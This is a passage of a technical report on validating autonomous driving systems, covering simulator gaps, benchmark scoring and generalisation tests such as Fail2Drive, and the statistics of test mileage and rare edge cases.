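The same simulated test may give different results each time it is run. Fremont and colleagues re-created four of their track runs in simulation, five times each with identical settings, and got different paths every time. They compared paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch between two timed paths in metres or seconds. The repeated simulations differed from one another by about 1 to 4 on average and from the track run by about 5 to 11. Their simulator was deterministic, so the variation must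 have come from the Apollo driving software or its connection to the simulator.

A case close to the limit may pass in one run and fail in another with no change to the software. Running it many times gives a better estimate of how often it fails in the simulator, but doesn't correct a fixed error. If the simulated car stops a metre shorter than the real one would, it will do so in every run.

### Using a simulator that is partly wrong

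A developer who has measured the gap can allow for it. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention a method called Sim2Val, which combines a few paired real and simulated runs with a statistical technique known as control variates. In its simplest form, the estimate of a real-world average is

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y}_n - \beta\,(\bar{x}_n - \bar{x}_N)$$

Here $\bar{y}_n$ is the average result of $n$ real runs, $\bar{x}_n$ is the average simulated result for the same $n$ cases, and $\bar{x}_N$ is the average over a much larger number of simulated cases. The factor $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction.

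Suppose a car keeps an average of 4.6 m from the pedestrian in 20 track runs and 5.2 m in simulations of the same 20 cases. Over 10,000 simulated cases, the average is 5.8 m, so the 20 cases were evidently harder than usual. With $\beta = 1$, the developer adds the 0.6 m difference between the two simulated averages to the track average and estimates 5.2 m for the real car.

How much this helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between real and simulated results. With the best choice of $\beta$ and a very large number of simulations, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by $1 - \rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.9, the 20 track runs give an estimate as precise as about 105 track runs would without simulation. At 0.3 the equivalent is only 22 runs, so the 10,000 simulations add very little.

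The method assumes that the 20 cases are a random sample of the 10,000. But developers usually send the cases that worry them most to the track, as the GoMentum team did, so the formula would need further correction. The method also cannot account for anything missing from both sets of cases.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

In older simulators, people have to build the street, the cars and the model of each sensor. Newer simulators learn at least part of this from recorded driving. Some reconstruct a recorded street so that a virtual camera can move through it, and others generate new images or traffic. The survey counted six studies that used neural rendering, the main technique for reconstruction, and 14 that used diffusion models, which many image generators also use.

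Stocco and colleagues described Waymo's SurfelGAN, which generates realistic sensor data without a hand-built virtual environment. Waymo has since announced a world model, a learned simulator that generates data for several sensors at once and lets the tester control what happens in the scene. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point to AlpaSim, a modular simulator that works with end-to-end driving systems. A tester can replace one part of the simulator at a time and see which replacement changes the car's behaviour.

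These simulators could add a lot to tests of judgement. A developer no longer has to wait for a test car to come across a mattress in the road, and the generated mattress may look much more realistic than an artist's model. The test can also run in closed loop.

A recording contains only what was visible from the path the recording car took. If the car under test moves two metres to the left and can see behind a parked van that blocked the recording car's view, the simulator has to generate what is there. It may generate an empty pavement or a child, and the recording gives no way to tell which is right. A careful driver has to use judgement about hidden spaces like this, so a simulator that tends to leave them empty would reward a car for ignoring them.

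Testers can partly check the views a simulator invents. They can build the simulator from one car's recording of a street and compare its output with a recording from a car that drove in a different lane. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend keeping the data for these checks separate from the data used to train the simulator, because otherwise a good match may show only that the simulator has memorised the street.

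If a simulated scene never occurred in reality, there is no real recording to compare it with, but testers can still check that it is consistent. For example, if the scene includes a mattress in the road, the simulated camera and lidar should show it in the same place, and it should not change shape as the car approaches. A test crew can also drop a real mattress on a track and compare the sensor readings with the simulated ones.

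The reactions of other people are much harder to check. A generated flood might produce realistic data for every sensor while the other drivers behave as though the road were dry, and there may be no record of what real drivers would do there. A failure in such a scene is still useful, because engineers can judge whether the car's action was a mistake in any plausible version of events. A pass is much less useful until someone has checked the behaviour the car was responding to.

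The checks also go out of date. Retraining a simulator can make it more accurate in some conditions and less accurate in others, so a comparison made before retraining may not hold afterwards.

### What a test track leaves out

A track test uses real tyres and real sensors, but the people are still simulated. At GoMentum, a motor and pulley pulled the dummy across the road in a straight line, and it paused for a preset time regardless of what the car did. In the run that ended in a collision, the car braked and then crept forward several times while the dummy stood in the road.

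A real pedestrian would probably have been watching the car. She might have stepped back when it crept forward and avoided a collision, although the car would still have driven badly. Or she might have taken the creeping as impatience and hurried across, which could have caused a collision in a run that the car passed with the dummy. A track result, like a simulated one, can therefore overstate or understate the risk of a collision on the road.

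The equipment also limited which cases the team could stage. It could not start the dummy automatically when the car reached a chosen distance, so someone started it by hand at the end of a countdown. Simulation had found a second group of unsafe cases, in which the pedestrian set off late, but the team chose others because these were harder to reproduce with the equipment. The comparison in the table covers only the kinds of failure that the track could reproduce.

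Driving conditions were also easier than in a city. GoMentum had freshly laid roads with clear markings, and cars had to stay below 30 mph. The test car used corrected satellite signals to find its position to within about 2 cm, which is much harder between tall buildings. A car that loses its way when lane markings have worn off could pass every test there. Bad weather is also difficult to arrange, and only three studies in the survey used chambers that make artificial rain, fog or spray.

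A developer could reduce some of these differences by wearing down the markings or bringing in more vehicles, but track tests already take a lot of labour. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up one scenario, then another half day for around 25 runs. Adding ten more road users would take far more work, and they still would not respond to the car.

Testers can get real human responses by having a person meet a virtual car. One study in the survey put a real pedestrian in a mixed-reality testbed, where she could react to traffic without being in danger. Her hesitation is real rather than programmed, but she may be bolder than she would be in the street because she knows the car cannot hurt her.

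## Whether high benchmark scores survive unfamiliar situations

Even a simulator that looks exactly like a real street could contain only situations that the car has practised. Researchers usually compare learned driving models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of recorded or simulated situations with a fixed scoring rule. Many benchmarks test a model on the same kinds of scenario that it trained on. A high score may therefore reflect judgement, memory, or a scoring rule that rewards something else.

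### Scoring a plan against a recording

The simplest open-loop score is path error, the average distance between where the software planned to be over the next few seconds and where the recorded human driver went. Its main weakness is that cars in ordinary driving mostly continue as they were, so software can score well by predicting that they will. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which a small network matched the best models on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving, using only the car's own speed and acceleration and no information about the road or the people on it.

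A plan that shows good judgement can also score badly on path error. Suppose the recorded driver passed a parked van at 50 km/h and nobody stepped out. A plan to pass it at 30 km/h, as the cautious robotaxi did in the safety-case example, ends up nearly 17 m behind the recorded car after three seconds, which counts as a very large error.

A high score in one type of test can be misleading about performance in another. In the 2023 competition for nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic, the planner that ranked first in open loop performed poorly in closed loop, according to Wang and colleagues.

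NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, still uses recordings, but it checks whether a plan would have been safe and made progress instead of whether it copied the driver. It scores a four-second plan with this formula:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

Each term runs from 0 to 1. $NC$ measures whether the car avoids causing a collision and $DAC$ whether it stays on the drivable surface, so causing a crash or driving onto the pavement can reduce the whole score to zero. $TTC$ measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, $C$ measures comfort and $EP$ measures progress along the route. A car that plans to stand still on a clear road but is perfect in every other respect scores 7/12, or 0.58.

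An extended version adds checks for traffic lights, lane keeping and driving in the right direction. It also waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke the same rule. This allows for cases like the fallen tree, where breaking a rule is the right thing to do.

The other vehicles in NAVSIM follow their recorded paths whatever the automated car does. A plan that cuts in front of another vehicle may therefore look safe, even though a real driver might have had to brake or swerve.

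A good NAVSIM score doesn't guarantee that a model responds to people, either. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 246 NAVSIM scenes with a pedestrian nearby to measure how seeing the pedestrian changed the plan. Where the pedestrian was on the planned path, only 1.9 per cent of responses were genuine avoidance. For every model, the median change was at most 3 cm in clearance and 8 cm in planned distance. Some models looked safe only because they planned to drive a short distance. The test was open-loop, so it can't rule out that a model would have braked a moment later, when the pedestrian was closer.

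### What the driving score rewards

Most closed-loop research uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Bench2Drive, one of its main benchmarks, has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of scenario, and it calculates an average driving score over $n$ routes:

$$DS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_{ij}$$

$RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed, and each of the car's $m_i$ infractions on that route multiplies the score by a penalty factor $p_{ij}$. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the car completes without an infraction.

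A car that completes a 200 m route but runs a red light and scrapes another vehicle scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 42. Another car on the same route obeys the light, finds the road closed after 80 m and waits there. Neither drive counts as a success, and the second car scores only 40, despite committing no infraction, because it completed 40 per cent of the route.

A system that hits obstacles can score higher than systems that stop correctly. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) parked two simulated cars opposite each other and narrowed the gap between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 m to nothing. Four of the gaps were too narrow to pass. At those widths, SimLingo, a model that drives with one front camera and a language model, hit the parked cars in all 12 runs and had an average score of 52.2. Three other systems stopped correctly every time and averaged between 37.8 and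 40.6. Hitting the cars did not always lead to a higher score. Another model, BridgeDrive, also hit them in every run but averaged only 36.1.

The score also depends heavily on route length, because each collision with another vehicle multiplies it by 0.6. A car that has one such collision on every second short route, and otherwise drives perfectly, averages 80. On a single route ten times as long, it would have about five collisions and score 100 × 0.6⁵, or about 8. SimLingo scored 85 on Bench2Drive but 22 on Longest6 v2, whose routes are about ten times as long. Part of that drop probably comes from multiplying more penalties together on longer routes, but Longest6 v2 also penalises slow driving, which may explain some of it.

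### How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop ones

Wang and colleagues collected published results for models evaluated on both kinds of test and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two scores rank the models in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Open-loop measure | Models | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Path error | 7 | −0.36 |
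| NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| No collision caused | 8 | 0.45 |

Across the seven models, path error and driving score had a correlation of −0.36. The direction is right, because smaller errors should go with higher scores, but a useful error measure would have a correlation near −1. With only seven models, a correlation at least as strong as −0.36 would occur by chance 43 per cent of the time. UniAD had the smallest path error and the second-lowest driving score.

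The NAVSIM score did much better. With $d_i$ as the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Three of the eight models had the same rank in both tests, four moved by one place and one moved by two. The squared differences add up to 8, which gives a Spearman rank correlation of 1 − 48/504, or 0.90.

By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.90 across only eight models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to almost 1. Driving scores also vary by about five points when the same model repeats the test, so models ranked next to each other could easily have swapped places.

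All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, so there is little difference to rank them by. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.45 is also compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. The weak result for collisions therefore does not show that avoiding them is unimportant.

SafeDrive, the model that moved by two places, had the best marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute its fifth place to caution, which Bench2Drive penalises when a car drives too slowly. But they took the driving scores from a version of the benchmark that reports slow driving separately, so that penalty should not have affected those scores. SafeDrive may still have lost points by getting stuck.

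A correlation of 0.90 means that a quick test on recordings gives a fair idea of how driving systems rank in CARLA. But neither benchmark tests driving on a real road, so both could miss the same weakness.

### Routes that differ in one unfamiliar element

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) presents a benchmark designed to separate general driving ability from memory of CARLA's standard scenarios. It has 100 pairs of routes that share the same stretch of road and the same traffic, but one route in each pair adds or changes a single element. For example, a deer may cross instead of a pedestrian, or a construction site may lack its usual warning sign. The changes fall into 17 scenario classes, and the rules forbid training on any of them.

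The researchers tested seven learned models three times each. Every model did worse on the unfamiliar routes. Success rates fell by an average of 22.8 per cent in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points.

SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3 per cent on the familiar routes to 55.0 per cent on the unfamiliar ones, a relative drop of 30.6 per cent. Its failure rate more than doubled. Its driving score fell much less, from 82.6 to 71.7, because that score gives partial credit for a flawed drive.

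Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four models that drove the familiar routes reliably: SimLingo; HiP-AD, which uses six cameras; TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar; and PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object from the simulator. They combined success rate and driving score into a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

| What the unfamiliar element required | Example | Average change in combined score |
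|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | Stopping at a completely blocked road | −53.6% |
| Steering round something | A parked car at an odd angle | −33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for something | An animal crossing the road | −7.2% |
| No reaction | A crowd standing on the pavement | −4.4% |

The models often applied a familiar response to a new object, but did badly when they needed a response that rarely appeared in their training. Slowing for a deer, for example, is similar to slowing for a pedestrian. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to animals with upright, human-like legs than to pigs or crocodiles.

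### Learned shortcuts

Much of the loss came from shortcuts, which are cues that accompanied the right action in training but weren't the reason for it. In CARLA's standard construction sites, the warning sign and cones always appear with the obstacle. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to zero. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones, and without them its score fell from 100 to zero, even though it received the exact position of everything still blocking its lane.

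PlanT 2.0 also made the opposite error. When a single mailbox stood on the centre line, outside the vehicle's path, the model made a large evasive manoeuvre, apparently because the mailbox was placed much like a construction cone. Both errors suggest that the model had learned a shortcut, reacting to cones instead of checking whether its path was clear.

Right of way is another example. CARLA's standard scenarios include emergency vehicles that take priority at a junction. When an ordinary car did the same, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often. Autoware showed a similar weakness at the Mcity roundabouts, but because it treated priority rigidly, not because it was trained on too narrow a set of examples.

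Some lost points do not reflect bad driving. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 per cent of scenarios when snow or stickers partly covered the sign. It still recognised the signs but stopped further back from the line, which CARLA penalised.

### The blocked road and the printed wall

In the blocked-road scenario, lorries, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. Stopping and waiting is a very simple way of falling back safely, but PlanT 2.0's combined score still fell by 69.5 per cent. TransFuser++ did best, with a fall of 26.7 per cent, but it did not stop reliably. In one run it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed.

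In the harder wall scenario, a large wall closes the road, and in four out of five cases it carries a full-size photograph of a street. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture and even identified a car in it. TransFuser++ also failed to react, although in addition to a camera it had lidar, which measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it. The combined score of zero means that every model also failed at the plain brick wall, so the photographs do not fully explain the failures. SimLingo noticed one wall, tried to avoid it by changing lanes and crashed.

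Few drivers will ever meet a wall across the road with a photograph of a street on it, so the wall test is weak evidence of how often such a model would crash. In a more common situation, with a small group of people walking in the lane ahead of the car, SimLingo collided in 87 per cent of cases, and its combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. It slowed down, but it often described a car or cyclist that did not exist, and it hit the pedestrians when they paused.

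These comparisons do not isolate unfamiliarity perfectly. The scenarios with a blocked road, a wall or people walking in the lane are each compared with the same route with nothing in the way. The drop in performance therefore includes the difficulty of handling any obstacle, and even a model that had practised on blocked roads might do worse there than on an empty street. The pairs that compare a pedestrian with an animal, or a car with an emergency vehicle, are better controlled.

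### What the rule-based expert shows

Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran a rule-based program, which follows hand-written instructions and reads the position of everything from the simulator. It succeeded on 97.0 per cent of the familiar routes and 95.3 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Nearly all the routes could therefore be driven safely, so the learned models' failures were not due to impossible tasks. Having exact positions does not fully explain the program's success, since PlanT 2.0 also had them and its success rate fell by 31.8 per cent.

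The expert's steady score on Fail2Drive does not show that rules cope better with the unexpected, because the researchers had extended the program specifically to handle the new scenarios. Bulat and colleagues later tested the same program on a road where a vending machine stuck out into the lane. The expert hit the machine in every run, although there was room to pass at every position they tried. Its steady score on Fail2Drive therefore probably depended on its developers knowing in advance what it would meet.

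### Results since Fail2Drive appeared

*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents its own model's Fail2Drive results along with further results for other models. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) reports one more result. The table compares these with the results of two of the original models and the expert.

| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes | Relative fall |
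|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 17.2% |
| RoG-DAgger | 80.0% | 66.0% | 17.5% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The best learned model now fails on 25 per cent of the unfamiliar routes, compared with 39 per cent for the best of the original seven. But the six added models still lost an average of about 21 per cent of their success rate when moved from familiar to unfamiliar routes, only slightly less than the 22.8 per cent lost by the original seven.

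*LEAD*, the paper that introduced TransFuser++'s successor, TFv6, reports that it set a new record on Bench2Drive with a driving score of 95. On Fail2Drive, TFv6 beats TransFuser++ by about 15 percentage points on familiar routes and 10 on unfamiliar ones, so the gap between its familiar and unfamiliar scores is wider than its predecessor's.

RoG-DAgger is the clearest exception. Zhong and colleagues raised SimLingo's success rate on unfamiliar routes from 55 to 66 per cent, while its success on familiar ones barely changed. SimLingo had learned from recordings of a competent simulated driver, which contain few near-collisions, so it had little practice in recovering from dangerous situations. Zhong and colleagues let SimLingo drive in closed loop, had an expert program take over shortly before a crash became unavoidable, and trained the model on what the expert did. They also trained it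 on safer plans for the moments before its own mistakes.

The resulting model slowed and stopped at blocked roads, although its training routes did not include that scenario. This is better evidence of a general ability than a higher score on practised routes. However, the researchers had also replaced the language model inside SimLingo, and some of the 11-point gain may come from that change, although the replacement performed comparably to the original in early trials.

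The ranking also depends on which unfamiliar situations a benchmark includes. BridgeDrive has the best unfamiliar-route score of the learned models in the table, but it drove into the parked cars in all of Bulat and colleagues' impassable runs, while TFv6 stopped every time.

To score such decisions directly, Bulat and colleagues proposed decision accuracy, which gives equal weight to going when it is possible and stopping when it is not:

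$$DA = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}) + P(\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked})\right]$$

A car that always stops scores 0.5, as does one that always goes and never touches anything it could have avoided. Across several kinds of scenario, the rule-based expert scored 0.74 and TFv6, the best learned model, scored 0.60. Models that reliably stopped at a blocked gap still rarely waited for a break in oncoming traffic before turning left. Stopping for a visible obstacle therefore does not show that a model can judge when to wait.

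### Models that reason in language

Some driving models describe the scene in words before choosing an action. Their developers hope that a language model trained on far more than driving will recognise situations missing from the driving data. SimLingo works this way, but it still had one of the largest drops in score on Fail2Drive.

Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo repeatedly on every Bench2Drive route, with and without language generation. Generating language improved the driving on 14.5 per cent of routes, made it worse on 23.6 per cent and had no clear effect on the rest. They then built BLUE, which adds a small network to SimLingo that switches language generation on or off from moment to moment. BLUE raised success on Bench2Drive from 67 to 76 per cent. On Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes it scored four points higher than SimLingo, but its relative drop from familiar routes was almost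 the same.

The pattern was similar on real recordings. ReCogDrive, another language-based model, scored 84.1 on NAVSIM when it wrote out its plan as text and 86.0 when it skipped the text. Choosing between the two for each scene gave 87.0.

Generating language also takes time. SimLingo needed about 1.4 seconds per decision, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 19 m. A simulator can hide this delay by pausing until the model produces its output, which is impossible on a real street.

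*AutoAgent0* (2026) uses language more sparingly. It calls a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Opus 5, only when rule-based checks reject every path that an existing driving model proposes. Opus 5 then chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing, which the same checks must approve. The method improved all three driving models tested on Fail2Drive, on both familiar and unfamiliar routes, and nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals.

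It is hard to tell how much of that improvement came from reasoning in language, because the researchers had also added detectors trained to find pedestrians and stationary obstacles. Much of the gain came from detecting people and animals that the driving model had missed. When no manoeuvre in the system's library was acceptable, the car stopped. That is usually better than a crash, but the system can still recover only in ways its designers provided.

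Other researchers are trying to give driving models more experience of rare events. *OpenLongTail* (2026) converts ordinary single-camera videos of these events into training scenes, and reports more robust driving in closed-loop tests in AlpaSim. *nuReasoning* (2026) adds written reasoning to recordings of rare situations and tests both the reasoning and the resulting plan. Testing both is useful because a car may not act on a correct explanation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, argues that developers of language-based models still have to prove that language improves the driving. It accepts that unusual road users or ambiguous human signals may sometimes require language-based reasoning, but warns that rare events are too diverse for any fixed set of scenarios to cover.

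### Research models and commercial fleets

The models in the tables are research systems, and most of them learned to drive in CARLA from a limited set of objects and scenarios, so these percentages don't measure how often robotaxis fail. A commercial developer can train on a far greater variety of real streets and add maps, more sensors and separate safety checks. *AutoAgent0* suggests that such checks can prevent many of the collisions.

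Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in reality, and they do not claim that their results transfer directly to real roads. Their argument is reasonable for a model trained in CARLA, which should be able to handle a missing cone there. It is weaker for commercial systems, since a car trained on real camera images might fail in CARLA merely because everything there looks artificial.

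The cause of the failures is more likely than the numbers to carry over to other systems. Any system that learns from examples can come to rely on a cue that happens to work on its training roads, and more data reduces the problem only if it includes situations where the cue doesn't predict the right action. A million recordings of construction sites with cones won't show what a system does at a site without them. A fleet operator could find out by running paired tests like Fail2Drive's on its own software in its own simulator, changing one element at a time.

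The closest evidence from a fleet developer comes from Waymo. According to Wang and colleagues, Waymo's researchers found that as they added data and computing power within one family of models, better open-loop results were consistently associated with fewer closed-loop failures. This relationship did not hold across different designs. Waymo can therefore use an open-loop score, which takes little computing power to produce, to compare larger and smaller versions of one design, but the finding does not show how any of them would handle a situation absent from both the training data and the test.

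## How much testing rare situations would need

Some situations will be missing from both the training data and the tests, however large these become. A developer can still estimate how often a vehicle will meet such a situation, and how far it would have to drive to show that it is safe despite these gaps. People on all sides of the argument use the same few calculations.

### Miles without a crash

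Suppose an automated vehicle has an average of $r$ crashes per mile and the risk is the same in every mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without a crash is then $e^{-rn}$. If that probability is only 5 per cent and the vehicle still has no crash, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is below $r$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

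Human drivers in the Michigan records had 3 crashes per million miles, so an ADS would need about a million crash-free miles to show that it crashes less often. Deaths are much rarer, and Koopman's figures in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* work out to about one per 97 million miles. To show that its death rate is lower than that, an ADS would need about 292 million miles without a death. With one death, the requirement rises to about 460 million miles, and with two, to about 610 million.

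The best-known version of this argument comes from a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. *Driving to Safety* calculates the miles needed for three kinds of claim, using American rates for 2013 of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
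| The rate is no higher than the human one (if no events occur) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row depends heavily on the size of the improvement. If the ADS had half the human death rate, about 1.8 billion miles would be enough. The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a slow test could end up comparing the ADS with drivers of a decade earlier.

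When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. According to the industry site Understanding Robots, Waymo, which grew out of that project, now has around 4,000 vehicles and says they had driven more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026. That is close to the smallest figure for deaths in the table, which Kalra and Paddock had called impossible to reach before release. But Waymo drove those miles on public roads, so they do not help a company that has to show its vehicles are safe before running them there without a driver.

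Developers can measure more frequent events much sooner, but these may be weak evidence about deaths. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) put the rate at which test vehicles disengaged from automated driving at about 100,000 times the fatality rate. A team could measure its disengagement rate precisely within weeks and still have almost no direct evidence about fatal crashes.

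### Why new software reopens the question

The formula assumes that the vehicle stays the same throughout. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that every software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience, and software updates may come as often as weekly.

Suppose 4,000 robotaxis each drive 150 miles a day, for a total of 4.2 million miles a week. A week without a death would show only that the fleet's death rate is below 71 per 100 million miles, a limit about 70 times the human rate. The fleet would need about 16 months on the same software to reach 292 million miles.

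A repair to the driving software can introduce a new fault. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue that field testing alone can rule this out only if the count of test miles restarts from zero after each fix. They accept that a developer could instead combine road miles with rigorous engineering analysis. Restarting the count is too strict for an update that changes only the passenger display.

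Bayesian statistics can give a developer partial credit for miles driven by an earlier version. *Closed-Loop Policies* represents the developer's prior beliefs with a Gamma distribution, whose parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ roughly correspond to earlier events and earlier miles. If the previous version drove 200 million miles without a death and the developer counts half of them, the new version needs about 192 million miles instead of 292 million. The developer has to choose that fraction, which is hard to justify, because the formula takes it as an input. Earlier miles might deserve more credit after a small, well-understood change and much less after the network is retrained.

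The assumption that every mile is independent also fails in a large fleet, because one event can affect many vehicles at once. Koopman, Kane and Black give the examples of floods, blizzards, clock changes and unusual Halloween costumes. A bigger fleet will accumulate miles faster, but it won't encounter annual events such as Halloween more than once a year.

### A thousand kinds of surprise

A fleet with a low crash rate so far may still have many kinds of surprise ahead of it. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 10 million miles on average. Together they produce one surprise about every 10,000 miles. After 10 million miles, each kind has a 37 per cent chance ($e^{-1}$) of not having occurred, so about 368 kinds remain unseen, and a new one turns up about every 27,000 miles.

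A single hazard that occurs every 10,000 miles, such as an odd type of traffic light, would come up about 1,000 times in 10 million miles of fleet driving. One successful repair would remove the whole problem, whereas each repair would remove only a thousandth of it if the problem were spread across 1,000 equally common kinds of hazard.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argued that if surprises on the road have a heavy-tailed distribution, developers may never reach acceptable safety just by driving, failing and fixing what failed. In such a distribution, each rare kind of surprise hardly ever happens, but there are so many kinds that together they make up a large share of all surprises.

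In an invented example, a third of surprises come from kinds that each occur once in 10 million miles, a third from kinds that each occur once in 100 million, and a third from kinds that each occur once in a billion. The table shows the average distance between new surprises if engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time it appears.

| Miles driven so far | One common hazard | 1,000 equally rare kinds | Heavy tail |
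|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| 10 million | None left | 27,000 | 13,000 |
| 100 million | None left | 220 million | 24,000 |

If there are 1,000 equally rare kinds of surprise, 100 million miles of driving is enough to find and fix nearly all of them. The same mileage under the heavy-tailed distribution leads to thousands of perfect fixes but reduces the rate of new surprises by only a little over half.

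Nobody has shown that the real distribution looks like the last column. Koopman expects a heavy tail because many surprises are unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the number of ways to combine such things is enormous.

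Because a surprise does not have to end in a crash, a developer can improve safety either by reducing the number of surprises or by making the vehicle respond better to them. In the heavy-tail example after 100 million miles, deaths from new surprises alone would match the human rate if about one surprise in 4,000 were fatal. Koopman (2026) accepts that developers cannot catch every edge case and asks whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk tolerable. He thinks they are easily a decade from that point, if they can reach it at all.

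In the meantime, he says, robotaxi companies use remote staff to supply the common sense the software lacks. This works only if the vehicle detects that it needs help, and the remote person may then need tens of seconds to understand the scene. A car at 50 km/h travels about 140 m in ten seconds, so it often has to reach a safe state before anyone can help.

### Estimating what is missing

A developer cannot count the kinds of surprise that the fleet has not met, but can estimate how often they will occur. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once:

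$$P(\text{next surprise is a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{N}$$

Here $f_1$ is the number of kinds of surprise seen only once, and $N$ is the total number of surprises recorded. If many kinds have turned up only once, the fleet has probably missed many similarly rare ones by chance.

In the example with 1,000 equally rare kinds, the fleet records about 1,000 surprises in its first 10 million miles, and about 368 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is therefore 37 per cent. With a surprise every 10,000 miles, a new kind should appear about every 27,000 miles, which matches the true rate. The developer can calculate this from the log without knowing that there are 1,000 kinds.

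*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) examines when such estimates are accurate relative to the size of the unseen share. Good–Turing works for heavy-tailed distributions, roughly those that follow a power law, but it can fail for light-tailed ones. The paper proves that no estimator can succeed for every distribution. This is fairly good news for road testing, because Good–Turing works best for heavy-tailed distributions, the case that worries Koopman most.

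The estimate still depends on how engineers sort surprises into kinds. If they record a deer, a pig and a crocodile as three kinds, each may count as a kind seen once and raise the estimate, whereas a single "animal" kind would have been seen three times. The right grouping depends on the software. In the Fail2Drive tests, two models coped better with animals that had upright, human-like legs, so a single category for animals would have hidden the models' weakness with other animals. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, which stops being true when a fleet moves from Phoenix to Boston.

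A learned system may need to meet a situation more than once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing estimate to situations seen fewer times than a threshold the developer chooses. If a system needed three examples of each of the 1,000 kinds of surprise, it would still have too few examples of about 92 per cent of them after 10 million miles. The paper applies its method to sensing on small devices, not to driving.

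Testers may also keep checking the estimate and stop when it happens to look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers an upper limit on the chance of an unseen type of failure, and this limit remains valid whenever testing stops. The researchers evaluated it on 1,000 draws of 3,000 sessions each from a set of 4,961 sessions with software agents. They could compare the limit with the true unseen share because they knew every failure in the full set, which nobody knows for public roads.

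### What coverage of a scenario list means

Scenario tests are meant to avoid enormous mileage by directly testing the situations that matter. Developers and regulators then want to know how much of real driving the scenarios cover, but a percentage can be misleading.

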